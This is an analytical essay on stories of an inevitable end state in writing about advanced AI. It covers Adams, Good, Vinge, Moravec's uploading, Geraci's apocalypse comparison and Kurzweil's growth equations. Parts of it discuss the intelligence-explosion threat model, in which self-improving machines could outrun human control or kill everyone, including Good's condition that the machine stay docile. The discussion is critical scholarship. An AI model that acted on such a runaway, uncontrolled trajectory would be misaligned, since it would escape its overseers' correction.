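# Stories of an inevitable end state in writing about advanced AI

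## What counts as a story of completion, and where the singularity came from

Much writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describes a final state to which the technology leads. In some accounts, people leave their biological bodies and live on as software. In others, intelligence spreads through the universe, machines solve every outstanding problem, or machines kill everyone. The best known account concerns the technological singularity, a supposed point at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people today to foresee. Scholars of religion and other critics have noticed that such accounts resemble religious teachings about the last days, and some suspect that this resemblance explains believers' confidence better than the evidence does. Defenders reply that they are making forecasts, and that resembling an old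 prophecy does not make a forecast false.

### Some older words

People on both sides of this argument borrow terms from the study of religion and philosophy, often loosely. Eschatology is teaching about how history, or the present order of the world, ends. Zoroastrians, for example, traditionally hold that the dead will rise, that good will defeat evil for ever and that God will make the world perfect.

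Apocalypticism is the belief that a better world will soon overturn and replace the present one, though in everyday use the word covers any belief in a coming catastrophe. In the visions of the biblical Book of Daniel, four beasts stand for four empires, and after the last beast God sets up a kingdom that never ends. Most scholars date these visions to the 160s BC, when a foreign king was persecuting the Jews of Judea.

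A millenarian movement expects a collective, imminent and total transformation of life on Earth. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers later settled on 22 October 1844. When Christ did not return that day, they called it the Great Disappointment.

A utopia is an imagined ideal society. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 for an island whose people own everything in common. He set the island in a distant part of the world in his own time, and nobody in the book expects history to lead to such a society. Teleology is the explanation of a process by the goal it supposedly moves towards. Hegel explained world history this way in his lectures of the 1820s, treating earlier civilisations as stages in a growing consciousness of freedom.

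An ending is a catastrophe with nothing better to follow, whereas a fulfilment is a new and better world. Daniel's visions contain both, since the beasts perish before the kingdom arrives, but a modern writer may expect only one, or decline to choose. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought that it might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

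A completion narrative is any story in which history reaches a final state that either resolves its problems or ends history itself. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established scholarly term, and a story that fits it can still be true. The claim that machines will abolish scarcity for good fits, as does the claim that they will kill us all. A forecast that solar power will overtake coal by a certain year does not fit, however bold it is, because history would continue afterwards with new problems.

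Five questions make such stories comparable:

1. What is the end state?
2. What force brings it about?
3. How certain is the author, and how soon does the author expect it?
4. What evidence does the author offer, and what would count against the claim?
5. What does the author ask the reader to do?

Most of the dispute is about evidence. Critics charge that confidence in an inevitable end state often comes from the shape of a curve or an image rather than from facts.

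### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal

The idea of the singularity has a forerunner older than the electronic computer. The American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) wanted to find a law for the speed of history. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he used coal as his measure. He estimated roughly that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power by the end of that period. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. He started with a 30,000-horsepower steamer in 1905 and halved the figure for each decade back to 1835, which gave him 234 horsepower, a result he thought accurate enough.

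That part of the curve rests on casual measurement, but Adams had no statistics from before 1820. For the earlier years he allowed theory to "assume what it likes", such as a doubling every fifty or twenty-five years, carried back to 1400. For the growth of mind he picked a formula of squares, and admitted that any other would do as well. Running the rate forward, he concluded that every American alive in the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and would be "a sort of God" compared with all earlier creatures. He considered that the human mind might grow as a vegetable does and reach a limit, but insisted that a law of acceleration would not slacken for human convenience. The chapter opens with the words "Images are not arguments", which is a good warning against its own method.

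Five years later Adams put dates on the end. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which carries the date 1 January 1909 and appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, starts from a borrowed piece of physics. Ice turns abruptly into water and water into steam, and Adams supposed that human thought also changes phase abruptly. His rule was that each phase lasts for the square root of the number of years in the phase before it:

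- religious phase: about 90,000 years, up to 1600
- mechanical phase: √90,000 = 300 years, from 1600 to 1900
- electric phase: √300, which Adams rounded to 17.5 years, ending in 1917
- ethereal phase: √17.5, or about four years, ending in 1921

By Adams's reckoning, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase had lasted a century longer, the limit would fall in about 2025, a difference he called negligible. He left open what would follow. It might be an indefinitely long stationary period or a change as surprising as that of water into vapour.

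Both dates have passed, and thought does not seem to have reached its limit on either. The arithmetic is also flawed, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If one counts in months, the mechanical phase lasts 3,600 months, the electric phase lasts 60, and thought reaches its limit in 1905, before Adams proposed the theory. If one counts in decades, it reaches its limit in about 1978. The formula itself contains no limit. Taking further square roots produces an endless series of phases whose lengths approach one year, and the series ends in 1921 because Adams ended it there. He also left physicists free to assign new values to the variables whenever one arrangement failed to fit the facts, so it is hard to say what could have counted against the theory.

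The argument over whether such ideas are science or religion also begins with Adams. Eric Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, traces how Adams applied the laws of energy directly to society. Hatch quotes a 1900 letter about the world's fair in Paris, where Adams watched the dynamos for hours at a time. Adams told a friend that some things at the fair "run close to the day of judgment" and that electricity was the new century's God. The literary scholar Max James (1987) attributes the gloomy predictions to a religious cast of mind, but grants that Adams would have credited his science. Both explanations could be true of Adams, and neither would correct his error about units.

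### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first computers and died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was accelerating and appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

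In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0. An exponential curve has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every ten years is finite at every date. Steady doubling like Adams's therefore never produces a singularity in the strict sense. Growth produces one only if the doubling time itself shrinks quickly enough. Nobody can tell from one secondhand sentence, which gives no date or mechanism, whether von Neumann had anything so exact in mind. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann was still speaking of normal progress, not of superhuman minds.

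### Good's intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the war, supplied the mechanism and returned to the idea of self-improving machines several times. Good (1962) gave the early version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably go on to match the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, meaning one far faster than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

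The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
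4. Each gain in intelligence makes the next gain easier. **This is the step that needs evidence.**
5. So improvement feeds on itself, an "intelligence explosion" follows, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows almost by definition from the first two, but the fourth does not. Good never states the fourth step and goes straight from the third to the fifth with the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine were better than any engineer at designing machines, each improvement might be harder than the last, because the easy ones come first. The outcome would then depend on whether the designer's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

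Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, compared this chain of improvements to nuclear fission in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A chain reaction runs away if each event sets off, on average, more than one further event. If each improvement leads to only 0.8 further improvements of the same size, the gains add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, for a total of five times the first gain. If the figure is 1.1, the total keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. The two cases can look similar in the first few rounds.

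In a 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence could have a ceiling. In that case, he wrote, we might have to be satisfied with machines that retrieve information, translate languages, and quickly write music and poetry, most of it uninspired by gifted human standards. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but gave no argument for this. In a note to the same essay, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, as a business can be too large to run.

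Later writers have mostly been more guarded than "unquestionably". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who worked at the same institute, wrote only that an explosion "may" follow human-level AI. Yudkowsky, who believes in the explosion, titled one of the last chapters of his long study of the returns on reinvested intelligence "An Open Problem". *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback into three loops: better software, better chip technology, and greater production of chips. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop has the shortest delays, but it may be too weak to drive an explosion by itself. The production loop is delayed by the time it takes to build factories. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning scientists, 29 per cent thought the explosion argument was likely to be broadly correct and half thought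 it unlikely. That survey is old, and opinions about a mechanism are poor evidence for or against it.

Good's second forecast was that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. No such machine was built by then, which counts against his timing but doesn't test his argument, because the argument starts from the assumption that one exists.

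Good also wanted such a machine built soon. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on its *early* construction, and he looked forward to a "deus ex machina", the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve the plot. He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. At least one online collection of quotations from Good cuts the sentence off before that condition, which makes it read as an unconditional promise.

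### Vinge and the date

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's mechanism. In a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he compared the moment when people create minds greater than their own to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He made the case at length in 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

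In his 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A colleague had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying "in thirty years" for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. As of October 2026, the period he gave has not ended.

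Vinge was much less definite about how it would happen. He listed four routes: a computer might become superhumanly intelligent, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might join with their machines so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. The argument has some force, because if four independent routes each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But the routes are not independent. By Vinge's own account the first three depend largely on hardware, so slow progress in hardware would make all three less likely. The routes would also lead to very different worlds, and preparing for a conscious internet would have little in common with preparing for a generation born with improved brains.

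Vinge thought competition made the singularity nearly inescapable. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantage that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote. This claim about how governments and firms behave needs its own evidence, since states have sometimes agreed to give up useful weapons.

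Vinge improved on Adams and Good in one respect, by describing what people would see if the singularity were not coming. He suggested that single neurons might compute far more than most people supposed, which would put the machines of 1993 short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep it rising. Machines would be very powerful but would never wake up, and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress. Processor clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but engineers kept computing power growing by running many processors at once, so the sign did not appear in the form he described. The signs he gave that the singularity was approaching were weaker, because he expected automation to move into higher-level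 jobs and ideas to spread faster, and both could happen without a singularity.

It is hard to say whether Vinge was describing an ending or a fulfilment. He thought human extinction possible, but he also imagined immortality and something like a society of benevolent gods. He concluded that the new era would be too different to describe in terms of good and evil, and he closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension. Vinge thought people could not stop the change but could influence how it began. He recommended more work on tools that amplify human intelligence, though he conceded that these might not be safer.

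### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" to mean several things. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
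| Event horizon (a limit to prediction) | Minds better than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | The feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, is predicting what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace once the thinkers driving it are thousands of times faster, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology improves at an exponential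 rate that itself grows, belongs to the first row and has the same problem.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A century of falling prices for computation is good evidence that change has accelerated, but it does not show that a smarter machine would find the next improvement easier, which Good's argument requires. The claim about prediction goes too far in its strong form, regardless of these trends. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, arguing that you would have to play as well as it did to know where it would move. That is true, but a beginner who could not guess a single move could still have predicted that it would beat an ordinary club player.

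Writers still switch between the senses. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is the accelerating-change sense. A reader who had Vinge's sense in mind would have taken him to mean that the human era was over.

Yudkowsky also listed and rejected a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", the casual verdict that the singularity is a religion for geeks. He complained that this verdict contains no thesis and engages with none of the other three meanings. His complaint is fair against the casual version, but a comparison with religion can have premises. The religion scholar Robert Geraci supplied some when he compared particular AI writers with particular Jewish and Christian apocalypses.

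## Moravec's uploaded minds and the comparison with ancient apocalypses

Geraci's chief example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked for many years at Carnegie Mellon University on machines that navigate on their own. Moravec gave an early version of his argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) and expanded it in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). The argument starts from measurements of the eye and ends with the conversion of the universe into thought, and some parts of it deserve much more trust than others.

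### From the retina to the brain

Moravec wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to do the work of a human brain. Since nobody understood most of the brain, he began with the part that scientists understood best, the retina at the back of the eye. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, calculated as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on its own patch of the image about ten times a second, which makes 10 million results a second.
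2. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. The retina therefore does the work of about 1 billion instructions a second.
3. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000".
4. The brain's work therefore comes to about 10 trillion instructions a second.

To estimate a date, Moravec plotted the cost of computing, which had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the twentieth century. The fastest commercial supercomputer of the day was 10,000 times too slow, and he thought such machines would close the gap in a little over twenty years. Desk computers were a million times too slow, and he expected them to take forty years.

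The compromise in the third step looks arbitrary, and it is. Neuron numbers alone would have given 1 trillion instructions a second, and volume alone would have given 100 trillion. But on a curve this steep, even a hundredfold difference moves the date by only about thirteen years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, listed how his answers had changed over three decades:

| When | Operations a second | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
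|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About a million linked chips, from a project on the scale of Apollo | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given as much effort as weapons laboratories received | In about twenty years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1999) | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

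For *Robot* he scaled by volume alone, which raised the target tenfold. The date hardly moved, because computers had meanwhile begun to improve faster.

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. Several supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, sooner than he had expected, and by 2025 a gaming graphics card that cost about $2,000 could perform roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. But no supercomputer of 2004 thought like a person, and Moravec estimated that the warehouse vehicles his company was then building had about the brainpower of a guppy. He had also expected inexpensive computers capable of running general-purpose robots by about 2000, and imagined software that would let these robots clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, but few households own such a robot in 2026.

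The forecast therefore depends on whether computing power is what holds AI back. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claimed that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get faster hardware. His best evidence was that their computers stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because they could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines, which cancelled out the progress in chips. Once their computers improved, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country.

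The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec what showed that these fields lacked computing power, when many people working in them thought the shortage was of knowledge (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Moravec replied, in part, that he was better at making up ideas than fighting for them.

His evidence from chess was weaker. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, noted that chess machines reached world-champion strength with about a thirtieth of the brain's power on his scale. He found this encouraging, assuming that the champion, Garry Kasparov, could apply about that fraction of his brain to chess. But he gave no independent evidence for the fraction, and he could have accommodated another result by changing it.

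Later events have supported Moravec more than Hanson's question suggested they might. The biggest advances in AI since 2012 came from neural networks that used enormous amounts of computing power. Moravec was right that hardware mattered, though he had expected robotics to drive progress and had compared the neural networks of the 1980s to slugs. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) forecast machines of human intelligence for 2040 and machines that surpass us for 2050, so those forecasts can't be tested yet.

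### Out of the brain and into the universe

Moravec wanted mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it continues there. In 1989 he wrote that long life would lose much of its point if we spent it staring stupidly at machines while they explained their discoveries to us in baby-talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help enough, because an improved human would still be made of protein and slow neurons, and would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

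In Moravec's account, the patient lies awake while a robot surgeon rests its hand, which is covered in microscopic instruments, on the exposed brain. The hand scans the first few millimetres of tissue and records the signals that pass between the neurons. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer, then gives the patient a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the real tissue and pass the program's output to the neighbouring neurons. Once the patient is satisfied that nothing feels different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer, then repeats the process until the skull is empty. The old body dies, and the simulation opens its eyes in a new one "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

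The button cannot test whether the patient has lost anything that matters to them. An accurate program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the old tissue would have sent, so the patient would report no difference either way. Moravec was confident because he took a person to be a pattern that any suitable machine can run. But he also imagined several copies of one person, each with its own adventures. This is awkward for his view, because all the copies continue the pattern, yet they are plainly not the same person as one another.

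No one can yet perform the scan, either. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and they had to slice up the brain to do it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map alone does not show how each cell behaves.

After the operation, Moravec's patient thinks a thousand times faster, keeps back-up copies on tape and travels between planets as a laser signal. With enough copies in enough places, permanent death becomes very unlikely. But this doesn't let people live for ever as themselves, because minds swap memories and skills until each person remembers mostly what happened to other people, and life, death and identity "lose their present meaning".

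In the last stage, a civilisation of merged minds spreads outwards from the sun and turns lifeless matter into thinking matter. Moravec called this process the "Mind Fire" in *Robot*. His reason, given in the essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, is that competitors have to use the matter and space they already hold more efficiently as the empty frontier runs out, and that computation is the most efficient use. This may be true if competition continues for ever and the competitors want computation, but we can't tell whether either condition holds from the retina or the price of chips.

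### Five features and four ancient texts

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) names three features that this kind of writing about advanced AI shares with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation in the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies that can live there. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) summarises Geraci's later work, which adds a divided universe and an end in two stages.

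The ancient texts he uses for the comparison include 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, Jewish works from the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70. He also uses 1 Corinthians, which Paul wrote in the 50s, and Revelation, a Christian book of visions probably from the end of the first century.

In 4 Ezra, an angel explains that God has made two worlds. The present one belongs largely to the wicked, and the one to come belongs to the righteous. Geraci compares this division to Moravec's preference for mind over body and machine over biology. The match is loose. Geraci himself points out in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity* that most apocalyptic believers objected to the bodies of sinful people, not to bodies in general. Moravec objected to neurons because they are slow, and his story has no wicked people. His contrast between a valuable mind and its disposable container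 owes more to Plato than to 4 Ezra.

Ezra and Moravec express a strikingly similar alienation. Ezra complains that it would have been better if the mind had never come out of the dust, because "we perish and we know it". In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Both writers find it scandalous that a mind should understand its own death. But Ezra also asks why God lets Rome prosper while Jerusalem lies in ruins, whereas Moravec is frustrated with human limits rather than oppression.

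Revelation ends with a new heaven and a new earth, without death or pain. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes Moravec's promise that the spread of robots will leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Both endings encompass the whole cosmos and abolish death. In Revelation, though, the holy city comes down from heaven complete, and the story is over. Moravec's civilisation is still improving itself on his last page, where he calls the thinking universe a prelude to greater things. His is an odd completion narrative because history continues after death is abolished.

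Geraci's strongest parallel is the transformation of the body. Paul tells the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, and that the living and the dead will change in the twinkling of an eye. 2 Baruch comes even closer to Moravec. In it, the righteous will take any form they desire, much as Moravec's surgical patient chooses the colour and material of a new body. Moravec even expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. But in 2 Baruch the earth first returns the dead exactly as they were, so that the living can recognise them, whereas Moravec's immortals eventually trade away the memories that would make them recognisable.

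Moravec's forecast, like 4 Ezra and Revelation, describes an end in two stages. In 4 Ezra the Messiah reigns happily for 400 years, then he and everyone else die, the world falls silent for seven days, and the dead rise for judgement. Revelation has a reign of a thousand years before the final renewal. In *Robot*, Moravec predicts that people will first retire comfortably on the proceeds of automated industry, and he told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he saw "no alternative but retirement". Biological life gives way only later. Geraci and Robinson find "obvious influence" here, but that is too strong, because any forecaster who distinguishes the next fifty years from the next thousand will produce two stages.

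The most important thing missing from Moravec is the judgement. The ancient writers wanted to know when the guilty would be punished and the faithful rewarded, and everything else in their apocalypses serves that purpose. Without the judgement, what remains is a story about escaping death and ignorance, which is still a large resemblance but covers only about half of what an apocalypse was for.

### Likeness, descent and truth

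Critics who make this comparison may be claiming that the stories share a structure, that the newer story descends from the older, or that the newer one is therefore false. Each claim needs different evidence, but writers easily move from one to another without saying so. In his 2010 article, Geraci describes "close structural and ideological parallels" between the modern books and the ancient movements, but also calls modern beliefs about uploading "the result of" Judaeo-Christian ones. The two texts are enough to show a parallel, but showing descent requires evidence of how the older ideas reached the modern writers.

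Scholars who study manuscripts know that two scribes can write the same correct word independently, so only a shared mistake suggests that one copied the other. By that standard, the case that Moravec borrowed from ancient apocalypses is weak, because most of what he shares with 2 Baruch is what any mortal might wish for. He headed his account of the brain operation "Transmigration", a word from beliefs about rebirth rather than from apocalypses. Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, traces Moravec's influences to Arthur C. Clarke and other science-fiction writers. In Clarke's 1956 novel *The City and the Stars*, a computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and periodically gives them new bodies.

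Geraci's best evidence for descent comes from Japan. There, he reports, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced robots, people offered prayers to a golden automaton in 1928, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. If mortality and access to computers were enough to make people hope for uploading, the idea should be as prominent in Japanese writing about robots as in American writing. Geraci finds instead that in Japan robots join the sacred order of the present world, and nobody needs to leave it. This supports the idea that religious surroundings shape what people want from machines. However, the comparison covers only two countries, which differ in many other ways, and Japanese fiction also includes stories of leaving the body, such as the manga *Ghost in the Shell* (1989), in which a woman's mind merges with a program.

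The historian David Noble traces a longer history in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He starts in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who held that the practical arts could help recover what humanity had lost at the Fall. He follows the idea through medieval monks, Columbus and Francis Bacon to the engineers of nuclear weapons, spaceflight and AI. The evidence is good for the earlier figures, who said openly that they worked for religious ends. It is weaker for modern engineers, because a historian who collects engineers' religious remarks will always find some, and many modern engineers do not say they work for religious ends.

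Meghan O'Gieblyn, an American essayist who lost an evangelical faith and later became absorbed in Kurzweil's books, found a more direct connection between Christian ideas about the last things and modern transhumanism. It runs through Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He believed that evolution was building a layer of thought around the Earth, and that all minds would eventually unite with God at what he called the Omega Point. His friend Julian Huxley, the biologist, wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. In 1957 Huxley published an essay called "Transhumanism", which is now the name of the movement to overcome human limits through technology. This history does not itself connect Teilhard to Moravec, and it has no bearing on whether Moravec's estimate of the retina is right.

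An older dispute between two German philosophers underlies these cases. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that the whole modern belief in progress is Christian hope without God. He thought that the Greeks saw history as a cycle, and that only the Bible taught Europeans to expect it to reach a destination, an expectation modern thinkers kept after they gave up the faith.

Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that in Jewish and Christian teaching the end comes from outside history, whereas progress comes out of what people are already doing. The idea of progress also had ordinary sources, such as astronomy, where each generation could correct the measurements of the last. But Christianity had left behind a question about the meaning of history as a whole, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer it. To do so, they stretched a modest idea about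 improving knowledge far beyond what it could support. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes over the position an old one has vacated.

Blumenberg's account fits Moravec better than Löwith's does. Moravec's cost curve is an ordinary observation about machines and doesn't depend on the Bible. He overreached when he extended it to questions about death, resurrection and the purpose of the universe, which his readers already expected a grand theory to answer. This would explain why his ideas resemble ancient apocalypses without assuming a hidden religious origin.

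None of this shows that Moravec was wrong. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler put the sun at the centre of the planets partly because he saw it as an image of God the Father. Similar convictions about divine order led him to decide that the five regular solids fix the distances between the planets. Only observation could show that he was right about the sun and wrong about the solids.

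Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six-step plot in religious prophecy and in warnings about AI, and concludes that policymakers need not worry so much about these warnings, which are interesting mainly for the ancient anxieties behind them. But one of the six steps is a rescue at the moment of danger, which Thelot illustrates with scientists who work out how to divert an asteroid. An accurate asteroid warning would therefore fit the plot as well as a false one.

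Geraci also makes a better argument, which is that no apocalyptic prophecy has come true so far, so there is little reason to believe the latest one. This is a fair point about track records, although failed forecasts about technology would be a more relevant record than failed visions. Geraci also concedes that measured trends are a more promising basis for prediction than visions. He then argues that exponential growth cannot last and that the step from warehouse robots to godlike machines is enormous, but these objections don't depend on the comparison with ancient apocalypses.

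The resemblance can still help explain why people write and believe such forecasts. If a forecast promises what readers have wanted for two thousand years, their enthusiasm is poor evidence for it, because they would probably welcome it whether or not it was true. The forecaster's own enthusiasm is poor evidence for the same reason. Moravec said he found it disappointing to think of machines exploring the universe without him. This gives readers little reason to doubt his retina calculation, but good reason to look much harder at uploading, where his wishes are strongest and his evidence is weakest. Geraci is mostly interested in how such promises attract money and public attention, which he says matters whether or not they are plausible.

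### Whose ending is it?

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, accepts much of Geraci's reading but thinks it leaves out race and empire. In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk," or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he objects to the word "our" in Geraci's phrase "our traditionally religious concerns". He argues that Geraci presents the concerns of the Christian West as everybody's. Ali found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted.

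Ali gives two examples of what this omission hides. Geraci describes the uploaded person as having a purified body, but never asks what happens to skin, one of the main markers of race, or why the people who imagine this future are mostly white Western men. Geraci also treats Western apocalyptic belief as if it had developed without enemies. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, who divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit, saw the Muslim ruler Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. Columbus shared Joachim's expectations and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. Ali argues that anyone who traces modern AI stories to this tradition must also trace them to the Crusades and the conquest of the Americas.

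Those criticisms are sound, and Geraci took them well. He and Robinson called Ali's essay a "powerful remonstrance" when they introduced it. Ali's larger thesis is harder to accept. He suggests that talk of AI apocalypse is a strategy, "albeit possibly one that is merely rhetorical", for preserving white dominance as other people challenge it. In his view, transhumanists are redrawing the line Europeans once drew between the human and the subhuman, this time between the transhuman and the merely human. Ali claims only that anxiety about losing this dominance is one cause of the movement among others. But his evidence is largely a pattern that recurs over several centuries, so he has the same difficulty as Geraci in showing that a resemblance reflects historical influence. He would need to show that the anxiety actually motivated particular writers or their backers.

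A broader version of the objection appeared in 2024, directed at the word "humanity". Anyone who promises to save all of humanity assumes that every people sees the same problem with the world and would welcome the same cure, but people in many traditions don't want to escape the body or the Earth. On this argument, Christian missionaries made the same assumption, and so does anyone who builds a single AI for everyone. The alternative would be for different peoples to build many systems around their own values.

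Moravec's text supports this more fully than his critics have noticed. His final civilisation is a synthesis of all life in the solar system. He wants to upload dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid, so that "their thoughts, skills, and motivations" can enter our culture, and to store what simpler organisms have to offer in data banks. He does not consider whether any of them, or any human community, might refuse, and this objection would hold even if all his dates proved correct.

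## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, step by step

Moravec read his dates off a curve of falling computing costs. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early machines for reading print and recognising speech, wanted to explain why the curve existed and what else followed the same pattern. He called his explanation the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) argued that progress speeds up because each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design new computers on existing ones.

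This is much like the feedback Good described, except that it began long ago and does not need a superhuman machine to start it. Kurzweil put it into equations in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, so we can see exactly what he assumed.

### The model

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil (2005) writes V for the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. The constants are c₁ to c₄.

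1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W. **Assumption.**
2. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V. **Assumption.**
3. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W.
4. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.
5. The resources that people devote to computing, N, also grow exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). **Assumption.**
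6. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by resources: dW/dt = c₂NV. **Assumption.**
7. So dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, and W is proportional to exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)].

The last expression is a double exponential, meaning an exponential inside an exponential. A quantity that goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 in equal steps of time is growing exponentially. If it instead goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million over the same steps, the number of zeros doubles each time. That is double exponential growth, and the quantity's doubling time keeps shrinking.

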